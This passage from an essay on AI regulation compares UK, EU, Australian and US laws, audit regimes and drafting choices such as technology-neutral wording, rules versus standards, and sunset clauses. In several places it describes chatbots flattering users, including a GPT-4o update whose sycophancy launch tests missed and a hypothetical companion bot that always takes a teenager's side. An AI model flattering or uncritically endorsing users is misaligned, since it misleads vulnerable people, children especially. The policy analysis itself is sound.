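Meanwhile, Ofcom has used its existing powers to open an investigation into a companion service called Novi over its age checks, according to the law firm Wiggin. In November, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, the same day it reported that eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots.

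Even after the extension, the new duties will concern illegal content, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. They would not cover a chatbot that flatters a student or calmly approves of hitchhiking.

### Broader risks in the EU, narrower ones in Australia

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering sycophancy. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights and elections, as well as negative effects on minors and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the platforms and search engines to mitigate these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, and lists options such as changing a service's design or testing its algorithms.

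The duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function. A small companion app could be more dangerous to each user but have no duty under Article 34. An app of any size that neither publishes users' content nor searches the web also probably wouldn't fit the definition of a platform or a search engine, much as in the UK.

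An Australian code that explicitly covers companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft such codes and the eSafety Commissioner registers them, or writes a binding standard if a draft is inadequate. The code requires providers to assess the risk that a chatbot will give children restricted material, such as pornography or content promoting self-harm. Riskier services need stronger safeguards, including age checks.

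| | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act | Australian code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | User-to-user, search and pornography services | Designated platforms and search engines | Includes companion chatbots |
| Risks to assess | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Systemic risks, including to well-being | Restricted material reaching children |
| Who chooses the measures | Ofcom recommends them in codes | The company, with suggestions in Article 35 | Industry drafts them and the commissioner approves |
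| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide turnover | A$49.5 million |

The hitchhiking reply probably falls outside both the UK and Australian lists. A designated service in the EU should consider it, since a tendency to approve children's dangerous plans is a risk to minors. But "systemic risk" is so broad that a company could write a long and honest assessment without testing for that tendency.

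### Published safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies a process rule to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above a compute threshold. Dickinson and Frazier expect fixed numbers like that threshold to become outdated. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to California's law, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027.

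A company can update such a framework for each new model without waiting for the legislature, but it can also weaken the framework. California requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This exposes the company to criticism if it weakens its commitments, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. And because the law enforces whatever the company has promised, the company takes the least legal risk by making vague promises.

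Neither law has much to do with how chatbots treat ordinary users. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sycophancy that slightly worsened the judgment of ten million people would not qualify.

### Whether procedures outlast models

The food safety rules support the claim that procedures last. HACCP took effect in American meat plants in the late 1990s, and plants still follow it with equipment its drafters never saw. It also seems to have reduced contamination. Coglianese and Lazer cite government sampling that showed Salmonella was roughly 10 to 60 percent less common after the rules took effect, depending on the product, but they warn that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes.

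The Online Safety Act shows that a process rule's scope can become outdated even when every step the rule requires still makes sense. Its requirements to assess and mitigate risks fit chatbots well enough that the government wants to extend them to more chatbots, but its definition of covered services was out of date within three years.

The documents that companies produce also go out of date. An assessment of one model version may be a poor guide to the next, and regulators may not review assessments fast enough to keep up. In 2002, officials at the two largest US meat inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the HACCP plans in their areas. Coglianese and Lazer worried that when a plant changed its process, its new plan would go unchecked for years. If regulators took that long to review chatbot assessments, most of the models assessed would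 already be retired.

Inspections of fish processors had a similar problem. Inspectors came once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could review only the paperwork.

### Compliance on paper in New York City

A process rule can also stay valid while achieving very little. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is one of the few process rules for AI that researchers have studied in practice. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results and notify applicants, but the law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be.

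For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites in the fall of 2023 as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether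 the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

The published audits were flattering. They mostly reported impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. US regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below it. Auditors in a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may have been rational, because a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination, while the city's penalty was at most $1,500 per violation per day and depended on somebody complaining.

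DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the law's first two years. When auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible for handling complaints. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

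The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The results may improve, but the first two years show that a process rule does little when companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody competent reads what they publish.

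### Auditors, publication and liability

Defenders of process rules can fairly reply that Local Law 144 was missing important parts. It required independent auditors, but they often couldn't do the job well. Employers usually rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data and underlying system. An operator that rents a chatbot model would put its auditor in the same position. The Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem by requiring the audited company to give auditors access to relevant data and premises. If the auditors object to something, the company has a month to report what it will do about it.

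Even when auditors have access, they have a conflict of interest if the companies they audit pay them. Coglianese and Lazer expect auditors chosen by their clients to be at least slightly lenient, so the regulator must also watch the auditors. California's SB 1119 will also require outside audits and faces the same risk.

Publication works better when outsiders know who has to publish. The European Commission publishes its list of designated services, so a missing report is visible at once. In New York City, an employer could withhold an embarrassing audit, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from an employer that had no tool. Publication also needs some consequence for bad results, or a company can disclose the same problem every year without fixing it.

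Liability for inadequate mitigation supplies that consequence, which Local Law 144 lacked. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, this liability raises *P₂*, the penalty for planning without following through. Ofcom has also begun to apply pressure earlier, at the assessment stage. According to MLex, an Ofcom official warned that several large platforms would have to update weak or incomplete risk assessments.

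But the penalty deters only if the regulator can tell good mitigation from bad, which takes expertise as well as staff. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. The inspectors on site could check whether a plant followed its plan, but most couldn't judge whether the plan was good.

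### Hazards that nobody assesses

In 42 of those 44 plants, the violation was an incomplete hazard analysis. This is the most serious weakness of process rules for new AI behavior, because every later step depends on the list of hazards. OpenAI's launch tests missed the sycophancy in a GPT-4o update because none of them covered it.

The text of Local Law 144 has a similar gap, because the audits it requires cover race and gender but not age. The first US settlement over bias in automated hiring, in 2023, concerned software that rejected older applicants. An employer using that software could have commissioned a flawless audit and posted it on time without checking for age bias.

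A chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose an operator assesses its companion chatbot for sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, and both risks are low. A new version with better memory then starts to bring up a teenager's old quarrels with friends and takes the teenager's side each time. No single reply is alarming, and the assessment counts as complete even though it doesn't cover this pattern.

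The company may also prefer not to know about some hazards. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never find, especially if it is expensive to fix. Management-based rules rely on the company's superior knowledge of its own product, which also lets it leave hazards out.

Legislators can reduce the problem by listing hazards that every assessment must cover and adding an open category for the rest. The Online Safety Act does this for services children are likely to use. Besides listed material such as pornography, a company must look for any other kind of content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, and tell Ofcom what it finds. Ofcom can therefore learn about new harms from companies that report them honestly. However, the category covers kinds of content, and a chatbot's habit of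 agreeing with a teenager over several months may be hard to recognize as content.

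## Technology-neutral wording

The UK's chatbot gap arose because Parliament had listed the kinds of service it wanted to regulate, and the list didn't include one-to-one chatbots. To avoid such gaps, drafters often use technology-neutral wording, which applies regardless of the technique or product design a company chooses.

Technology neutrality became a principle of EU law through telecommunications. In a 2002 directive, the EU told national regulators neither to require nor to favor a particular type of technology. Phone calls could travel over copper wires, mobile networks or the internet, and the EU wanted competition to determine which succeeded.

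### Three meanings of neutrality

In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), Reed asked whether technology neutrality is "as desirable as motherhood and apple pie" and noted that its supporters use the term in different senses. Koops had already analyzed those senses in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006). Craig reduces them to three broad ideas in *Technological Neutrality*, a chapter on Canadian copyright law.

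Technology-neutral wording in law has three aims. The first is equal treatment, so that the law doesn't favor one technology over another. The second is a focus on effects, so that the law regulates what people do to each other and not the tools they use. The third is durability, so that legislators don't have to rewrite the law whenever technology changes.

Treating technologies equally can conflict with focusing on their effects. Suppose children trust a chatbot's spoken flattery more than the same words on a screen. Equal treatment would favor one rule for both, but a focus on effects might justify a stricter rule for voice.

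Judges who agree on the principle can also disagree about what it requires. In *Robertson v. Thomson* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada heard a case about a newspaper publisher that had put freelancers' articles in an electronic database. All nine judges accepted that copyright law should be neutral between media. Four thought the database was the electronic equivalent of old newspapers stacked on a shelf, so the publisher was allowed to create it. The other five thought the database split the newspaper into separate articles, which the publisher had no right to reproduce without the writers' permission.

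Neutral wording works for rules about a behavior, a harm or a procedure, but it can make any of them too broad. A legislature worried about the hitchhiking reply could forbid businesses from encouraging a child to take a serious physical risk, require them to take reasonable care to keep a service from injuring children, or require them to assess a service's physical dangers before opening it to children. All three rules would stay valid if the model changed. But the ban on encouragement would also apply to a skateboard shop, and the duty to assess danger would apply to every swimming pool. To avoid this, the legislature would have to define which businesses it meant, and the definition would probably mention a technology.

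### Whether harms outlast techniques

The case for neutral wording rests on the assumptions that harms outlast the techniques that cause them, that legislators can describe a harm or an act without naming a technique, and that courts can apply the description to cases nobody foresaw.

Defamation law supports the idea that the same harms persist as technology changes. Dickinson explains that liability depends on being at fault for publishing a false and damaging statement, not on who or what composed the words. A Georgia court held a phone company liable for printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The same principles could apply to ChatGPT's false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery.

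Early elevator laws regulated technical details such as the strength of ropes, and many states made it illegal for anyone under 18 to operate an elevator that traveled faster than 200 feet per minute. Those age limits became pointless once passengers pressed the buttons themselves, but a building's owner still has to take reasonable care that its elevator is safe.

The copyright scholar Brad Greenberg is more skeptical, calling the principle "often self-defeating" in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) summarizes one of the objections by comparing legislators to a farmer who can imagine a sharper plow but not a combustion engine. Legislators can't know whether applying today's law to tomorrow's technology will serve the law's purpose. Social norms may also change, in which case a durable law preserves the old ones.

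The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows how this can happen. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish hackers and extended it in 1996 to practically every computer connected to the internet. As computers became common at work, an employee who checked personal email against company policy had arguably "exceeded authorized access" and committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading 6–3 in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a license plate database for personal reasons.

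Breaking into computers was still harmful in 2021, so the premise of the law against it held, but the law had also come to threaten ordinary conduct. New York's ban on output that implies a "personal relationship" with a minor could do the same if most software eventually addresses its users as if it knew them.

### Whether drafters can avoid naming a technique

A law can depend on a technology without mentioning it. Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, calls a law's hidden assumptions about technology its "technological mindset" and argues that they often become visible only when a new technology doesn't fit them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive was more neutral than Birnhack expected of a text drafted in the early 1990s, but it assumed that a company collects personal data, stores it in something like a database, uses it and perhaps passes it on.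 A language model that has learned a person's details in training doesn't fit these assumptions well, because there may be no single record to correct or delete.

Dickinson and Frazier give the US Copyright Act of 1976 as another example. It protects original works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts have struggled to apply it to works that people make with AI. Congress had prepared for new media, but AI also raised the question of who counts as an author.

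The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 relied on a much narrower definition. Record companies feared that digital recorders would let people make perfect copies of copies, so Congress required makers of "digital audio recording devices" to pay a royalty and build in a system that blocked serial copying. In 1998, Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music transferred from a computer. The recording industry sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Diamond.

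The court relied on the law's definitions, under which a device was covered only if it could copy from a "digital musical recording", meaning an object containing sounds and little else. A computer's hard drive also contains programs and other files, so it didn't count as one, and a player that copied from it wasn't covered. The computer was exempt because copying music wasn't its primary purpose. As a result, the law didn't cover the machines people would use for most of their music copying over the next decade.

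Neutral wording would have closed this gap, but it might have prevented the law from passing. A rule for "any device that copies digital music" would have made computer manufacturers pay the royalty. The court noted that excluding computers was part of a compromise between the industries.

### Whether courts can apply old words to new cases

Courts have sometimes read old wording very broadly. Leenes describes how the Dutch Supreme Court decided that a theft provision could cover electricity. The court reasoned that the provision was meant to protect people's assets and that electricity, like other assets, has value and can be transferred.

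In 2012, a federal trial court applied the US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 to the streaming service Hulu. Congress had passed the Act after a newspaper published the titles of videos that a Supreme Court nominee's family had rented. The Act prohibits a "video tape service provider" from disclosing what a customer watches. That term seems tied to one technology, but its definition also includes businesses that supply "similar audio visual materials", and the court relied on those words. As Birnhack recounts, the court held that Congress cared about the content and not how viewers received it.

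Four neutral words therefore kept the law applicable after video stores disappeared. Congress helped by updating the law in 2012, according to EPIC's *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope* (2026). Later disputes concerned other parts of the text. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA “Consumers”* (2026) lists three that recur: which businesses the law covers, whether data from cookies identifies a person, and who counts as a consumer.

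In January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to resolve the dispute over who counts as a consumer in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026). The law protects any "subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider, and the plaintiff had subscribed to a free sports newsletter. In 1988, renters paid for tapes at a counter, so nobody had to ask whether reading the store's newsletter made someone a consumer. WLF's *Salazar v. Paramount* (2026), which describes a brief filed on June 30, warns that a broad reading would seriously restrict targeted advertising.

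Greenberg objects to relying on courts because the result depends on each judge's perspective. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts used different legal grounds to hold them liable, partly because the systems had different designs. Linford largely accepts this criticism, though he thinks judges can handle the problem better if they recognize it.

Companies also bear the uncertainty until a court rules, as railroads do under a general duty to prevent fire hazards. Koops concludes that legislation should be abstract enough to last but still provide enough legal certainty, and that the right balance depends on the goal and how quickly the technology is changing.

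### Naming the technology, or not legislating

Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argues that surveillance statutes should name technologies. Such statutes become outdated sooner, but Ohm considers this an advantage because legislators must then reconsider how much power the police should have. Under a technology-neutral statute, that power can grow with every new device without a vote.

The history of American surveillance law gives this argument only limited support. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), parts of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 are decades out of date. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, proposes more neutral rules because electronic messages still lack some of the protections against interception that spoken conversations and phone calls have.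 In forty years, the law's obsolescence hasn't made Congress close that gap. State legislatures have acted faster on chatbots, and California passed SB 1119 a year after SB 243. But legislatures may lose interest once chatbots are no longer in the news.

Greenberg proposes a compromise called "technological discrimination". A law would name the categories of technology that legislators know about and use neutral wording within each category. Courts and agencies would decide whether an invention belonged in one of these categories. Linford objects that this creates a fuzzy boundary around every category instead of one around the whole law. Chatbot laws would have the same problem. If a legislature wrote separate rules for companions, tutors and toys, a talking bear that helped with spelling and remembered the child's worries would fall into all three categories.

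Dickinson advises legislatures to hold back and let the common law, which judges develop case by case, apply to AI. In Dickinson's view, the law of negligence, product liability and fraud is already technology-neutral. Dickinson acknowledges that some AI cases will be difficult, such as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can find a particular design flaw.

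This argument works best for injuries that courts already recognize. It is little help to the student whose essay was overpraised, because the student would have no claim against a flattering adult either. A legislature that considers such flattery harmful to children has to create a new duty and decide how to word it.

### The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that it described as future-proof, with a definition of AI that was as technology-neutral as possible. Most of the proposal's requirements depended on what a system was for. Software for grading exams or screening job applicants would face strict requirements, while most other software would face few or none. The proposal also banned some practices, including certain kinds of manipulation.

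ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the model behind it didn't fit this structure. The same model could write a poem, grade an exam or advise a patient, so it had no single purpose for the law to regulate. Legislators were still negotiating the law, so they added a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of these models must provide technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and comply with EU copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

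France, Germany and Italy initially opposed separate tiers for these models, arguing that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had already used neutrality to argue for a law aimed at one technique, machine learning. It objected that the Act's definition of AI also covered simpler systems, although only machine learning raised the problem of decisions that nobody can explain.

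In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) treats the late chapter as proof that legislators can't anticipate what AI will do. Schrepel argues that nobody can deduce new capabilities from earlier models, so a rule designed to endure unchanged will become irrelevant or harmful. The timing of the AI Act supports the point about foresight. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the Act would already have been in force, and adding the chapter would have required an amendment. But unforeseen capabilities don't make every rule obsolete. The Act also contains a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which applies to GPT-6 as easily as to GPT-3.

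Research on future-proof regulation suggests three factors for judging whether a law will last. The legal scholar Nikita Divissenko emphasizes two of them, whether the law's scope can cover new technology and whether it can anticipate new risks. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo adds whether its enforcement will endure.

The AI Act's scope benefited from both technology-neutral and technology-specific wording. Its broad definition of AI covers techniques other than machine learning. The chapter on general-purpose models names a technology, and this made the law more durable by covering products that rules about particular uses would have missed.

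The Act does less well at anticipating risks. Developers of high-risk systems must look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which by definition exclude those that nobody expects. The Act also leaves much of the detail to standards bodies where industry has great influence. Enforcement looks more promising on paper because the Act created a permanent AI Office within the Commission, but its success will depend on funding and political support, which the Act can't guarantee.

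The Act's most technology-specific provision presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform on decimal numbers. The category was meant for a few exceptional models, and few had crossed the threshold when legislators chose it in 2023. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. Training runs have grown since then, and the category now includes many ordinary commercial models.

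The threshold can also miss capable models. Developers keep getting more capability from each operation, so a model under the limit today may be more capable than one that exceeded it in 2023. The Commission can change the number without a new act of Parliament, which makes this flaw easier to fix than a bad definition in a statute. But even a threshold that was always up to date would be of little use for behavioral requirements, because a small model can flatter a lonely teenager as effectively as a large one.

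### Three products and two definitions

State chatbot laws have to specify whom they apply to, which neutral wording leaves open. California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, some video game characters, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

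New York's definition is much broader than the word "companion" suggests. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The system doesn't have to simulate a relationship or remember anything. The bill exempts systems that businesses use internally and narrow tools that can't respond on other topics.

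| Product | California SB 243 | New York S9051-B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that can also discuss other topics | Probably outside, if used only for technical help | Covered, except for internal business use |
| Plush toy that talks using a language model | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Covered |

A coding agent writes and runs programs on a user's behalf. Most are built on general models, so a 16-year-old who is learning to program could also ask one about a breakup. In California, the exclusion depends on what people use the agent for, so its status becomes unclear once some users start to confide in it. In New York, the agent loses the exemption if it can answer such questions. The restrictions on companions then apply, and they might prohibit the agent from saying "I prefer your second version of this function" because that is a personal opinion.

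The toy is the easiest case because it is designed to be a child's friend. California's exclusion for voice-activated speakers wouldn't apply, since the toy sustains a relationship and invites affection. But suppose the toy used AI to understand the child and chose its replies from 10,000 lines that actors had recorded. This would not make it any safer for the toy to tell a child to keep a secret. California's definition would probably still cover the toy, but New York's requires generative AI, so New York's law might not apply unless the toy met the state's older definition of an AI companion, which the new law incorporates.

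An update can bring a product like the general assistant within a law's scope. If the assistant has no memory, its developer could argue that it falls outside California's definition because it can't sustain a relationship from one conversation to the next. That argument becomes much weaker once the assistant remembers a user's friends and worries, even if the underlying model is the same. New York's law has a more stable scope because it covers the assistant with or without memory.

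New York's exemptions may become outdated sooner. One covers a system that is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose," which sounds like an older customer service bot that followed a script. Modern bots usually run on a general model instructed to stay on topic, and a persistent user can often get around those instructions. Under a strict reading, the exemption will cover fewer products as companies replace their scripted bots, and a store's shopping assistant may have to follow rules written for AI companions. Birnhack recommends looking for this kind of hidden assumption, which appears here even though the law's main definition is fairly broad.

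Legislators could avoid some of these problems by setting the scope of each duty separately. A rule against telling children to keep secrets from their parents could apply to every business that talks to children, since few have a good reason to do it. A rule against flattery needs a narrower scope, or it would also apply to piano teachers who praise beginners.

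## Precise rules, general standards and who may update them

After deciding whom a duty covers, a legislature must decide how much detail to write into it. It could require operators to take reasonable care not to mislead children with praise, or it could specify the phrases, tests and pass marks that count. The detailed version gives operators more guidance when it passes, but it is also more likely to be wrong two years later.

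### When a precise rule pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the best-known economic analysis of this choice, Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argues that a precise rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to research the problem and settle the answer in advance. A general standard costs more each time someone uses it, because a company deciding what to do has to work out what the words require, and so does a court that later judges its actions. Precise rules therefore make the most sense for situations that come up often.

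*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes rules from standards only by when their content is decided. A rule might list in advance the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would prohibit releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a spill, whether the substance was hazardous. The amount of detail is a separate matter. Tax codes, for example, are rules that are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay.

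On this definition, whether a law works as a rule or a standard depends less on its wording than on what people know in advance. If everyone expects courts to rely on a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, the general standard already works much like a rule. New York could get the same effect without amending its law. If the attorney general published twenty sample replies to teenagers and marked which ones counted as flattery, operators would know much more than they can learn from the statute.

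Model turnover can be added to Kaplow's comparison with some invented numbers. Suppose a precise rule about flattery costs $2 million more to write than a general standard and saves $10,000 of legal work in each of 100 cases a year. It saves $1 million a year, so it must stay valid for two years to pay for itself. In general,

*T = F / (N · c)*

where *T* is the number of years the rule must last, *F* is the extra cost of writing it, *N* is the number of cases a year and *c* is the saving per case.

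| Cases a year | Yearly saving | Time to recover $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200,000 | 10 years |
| 100 | $1 million | 2 years |
| 1,000 | $10 million | About 10 weeks |

GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down. At 100 cases a year, a rule that fit only that model would save about $1.3 million in that time and never recover the rest of its cost. But some rules can outlast the model. A ban on telling children to keep secrets would still apply to the successor, while a limit on the temperature setting could become useless with the next release.

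If an agency could revise the rule every 16 months for $300,000, it would recover all its costs during its second version. A precise rule can therefore be worth writing in a fast-changing field if someone can revise it cheaply.

This arithmetic leaves out errors. A ban on opening replies with compliments would take very little legal work to apply, but a chatbot could comply with it and still endorse a child's dangerous plan. The savings on legal work would not make up for allowing that.

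The example also leaves out deterrence, which Kaplow's analysis includes. People are more likely to follow a precise rule because they can more easily learn what it requires. Most of the benefit of a law against flattery comes in conversations that never lead to a case.

Finally, companies need notice, and uncertainty costs them money even if nobody sues. If a clear rule saved 400 operators $5,000 each in legal fees, those savings alone would cover the $2 million. New York's operators have 65 days between the governor's signature and the law's effective date, which LaCasse calls a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. In that time, they also have to guess what "flattery" means. By contrast, the state gave social media companies 180 days to comply with the rules under its SAFE for Kids Act, according to *New York's Safe for Kids Act sets new social media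 rules* (Russo, 2026).

A more formal model includes obsolescence directly. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, treat a law's level of detail, *s*, as something legislators choose. Leaving aside how specialized the courts are and how complex the subject is, legislators should choose *s* to maximize

*N · V(s, ω) − F(s, λ) − N · C(s)*

Here *N* is how often people apply the law and *V* is its value each time. Detail increases that value, but by less when *ω*, the rate at which the law becomes obsolete, is high. *F* is the cost of writing the law, which rises with detail and with *λ*, the difficulty of legislating. *C* is the cost of deciding one case, which falls as detail increases.

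Frequent use therefore favors more detail, and rapid change favors less. If both increase, the model doesn't determine in general whether rules should be more or less detailed. Both are high for chatbots, because huge numbers of people use them and each version lasts only months. An argument for general wording that mentions only the speed of change leaves out the effect of frequent use.

The difficulty of legislating, *λ*, includes bargaining between parties and fitting a new rule into existing law. As *λ* falls, the best level of detail rises. A legislature could therefore justify more detail by assigning it to a body that can write and revise it more easily.

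### A general duty with detail underneath

In a layered law, the statute sets a general duty, and a regulation, code or technical standard supplies the detail. Ofcom's codes do this under the UK's Online Safety Act. For the most advanced AI models, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests the sample principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". An operator could learn almost nothing from that principle about what to do, so the regulation, code or standard beneath it would have to supply most of the practical guidance.

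New York's chatbot law instead lists twelve categories of unsafe feature and lets the attorney general add any other design feature that simulates companionship or a personal relationship, or that deceives minors. The New York State Senate's text also lets the attorney general make any rules necessary to carry out and enforce the law.

These powers would help if models developed a new way of seeming like a friend. They might not help when a model calmly approves of a hitchhiking trip, since that doesn't simulate companionship. The attorney general could argue that the approval deceives minors, because the law's definition of deception extends to "credulous and unthinking minors". But an operator could reply that a bad opinion isn't a deception.

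The law gives no express power to remove a feature from the list. If the ban on using health information from earlier sessions began to block harmless reminders about allergies, the attorney general could interpret it narrowly or decline to enforce it. Neither would protect an operator as well as an amendment, because a court could reject the interpretation and the next attorney general could start enforcing the ban. The law also has no review or expiry date.

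The chatbot law handles age checks better, with a general standard that applies until detailed rules take effect. Operators must use a "reasonable" method that is hard to get around and keeps little personal information. They must also offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous. The law takes effect on January 1 and the state's age-check rules for social media follow on January 25, so the general standard should apply for at least the period between those dates.

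Those social media rules show how much detail a legislature can usefully delegate. The SAFE for Kids Act required the attorney general in 2024 to write them. *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* (Winecoff, 2026) reports that they limit how often a method may mistake a minor for an adult and require an outside body to certify each method every year. They don't limit how often a method may mistake an adult for a minor, and Winecoff thinks this omission will encourage companies to choose methods that wrongly shut adults out. Detailed rules about flattery would similarly need to limit unwarranted criticism, or they would reward models that discourage everyone.

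### Technical standards and codes of practice

The EU AI Act leaves much of its detail to harmonized standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Act states a requirement in general terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy for a high-risk system. A company that follows the relevant standard is legally presumed to have met the requirement. It may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

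For general-purpose models, the Act also relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Developers can sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance, or find their own way to comply. Both European instruments give companies more freedom than New York's clause does. A company can depart from a technical standard or a code without automatically breaking the law, whereas a feature that New York's attorney general adds to the list becomes unlawful.

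A legislature that refers to a technical standard must also choose which edition it means. A fixed reference names one edition, so the legal duty stays the same when the standards body publishes a new one. An automatic reference points to the latest edition. If the standard were a test of sycophancy, a fixed reference would let developers train against the same questions for years, while an automatic one would let whoever maintains the test change what the law requires.

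Pennsylvania has tried referring to both the latest version of an outside document and a fixed one. Its workers' compensation law once required doctors to rate injuries using the "most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's guides. In 2017, the state's supreme court struck down that provision because it gave lawmaking power to a private association. The next year, the legislature replaced it with a reference to a printing from April 2009. The association has since revised its guides, but those revisions don't change the statute.

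In the EU, a new edition of a harmonized standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A public body therefore has to approve each update, which protects accountability but takes time.

### Review dates and sunset clauses

Delegating the power to update a rule helps only if somebody uses that power. A review date forces officials to look at a law again, and a sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

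The right tool depends on how the law has failed. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Favaretto Salvador, 2026) draws on a review of 62 works to identify four forms of obsolescence. People may stop obeying a rule, the rule may stop producing its intended effect, its purpose may disappear, or it may start to cause unexpected harm. In each case, changed circumstances have made one of the rule's assumptions wrong. For example, New York required drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel, which assumes a person is driving.

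A power to add features can help when a rule no longer covers the conduct it was meant for. But a rule that has lost its purpose or become harmful has to be narrowed or removed, and New York's attorney general doesn't clearly have the power to do that.

A sunset clause deals with both, but it can also end a law that still works. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them repeatedly, but three lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate hadn't agreed on a renewal, not because Congress had found them outdated. If a ban on encouraging self-harm lapsed in the same way, children would lose a protection they still needed.

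A rule without an expiry date, however, can be enforced again unexpectedly after years of disuse. Favaretto Salvador recounts that in 1977 a court convicted the editor and publisher of a gay newspaper of blasphemous libel, more than 50 years after the previous conviction for that crime. The same could happen with New York's longer list of prohibited features if some of them went unenforced for years.

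Review dates are safer but weaker. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changes. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself, but only the EU's legislators can change the bans. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, Schrepel complains that even the changes the Commission can make are slow and often politicized.

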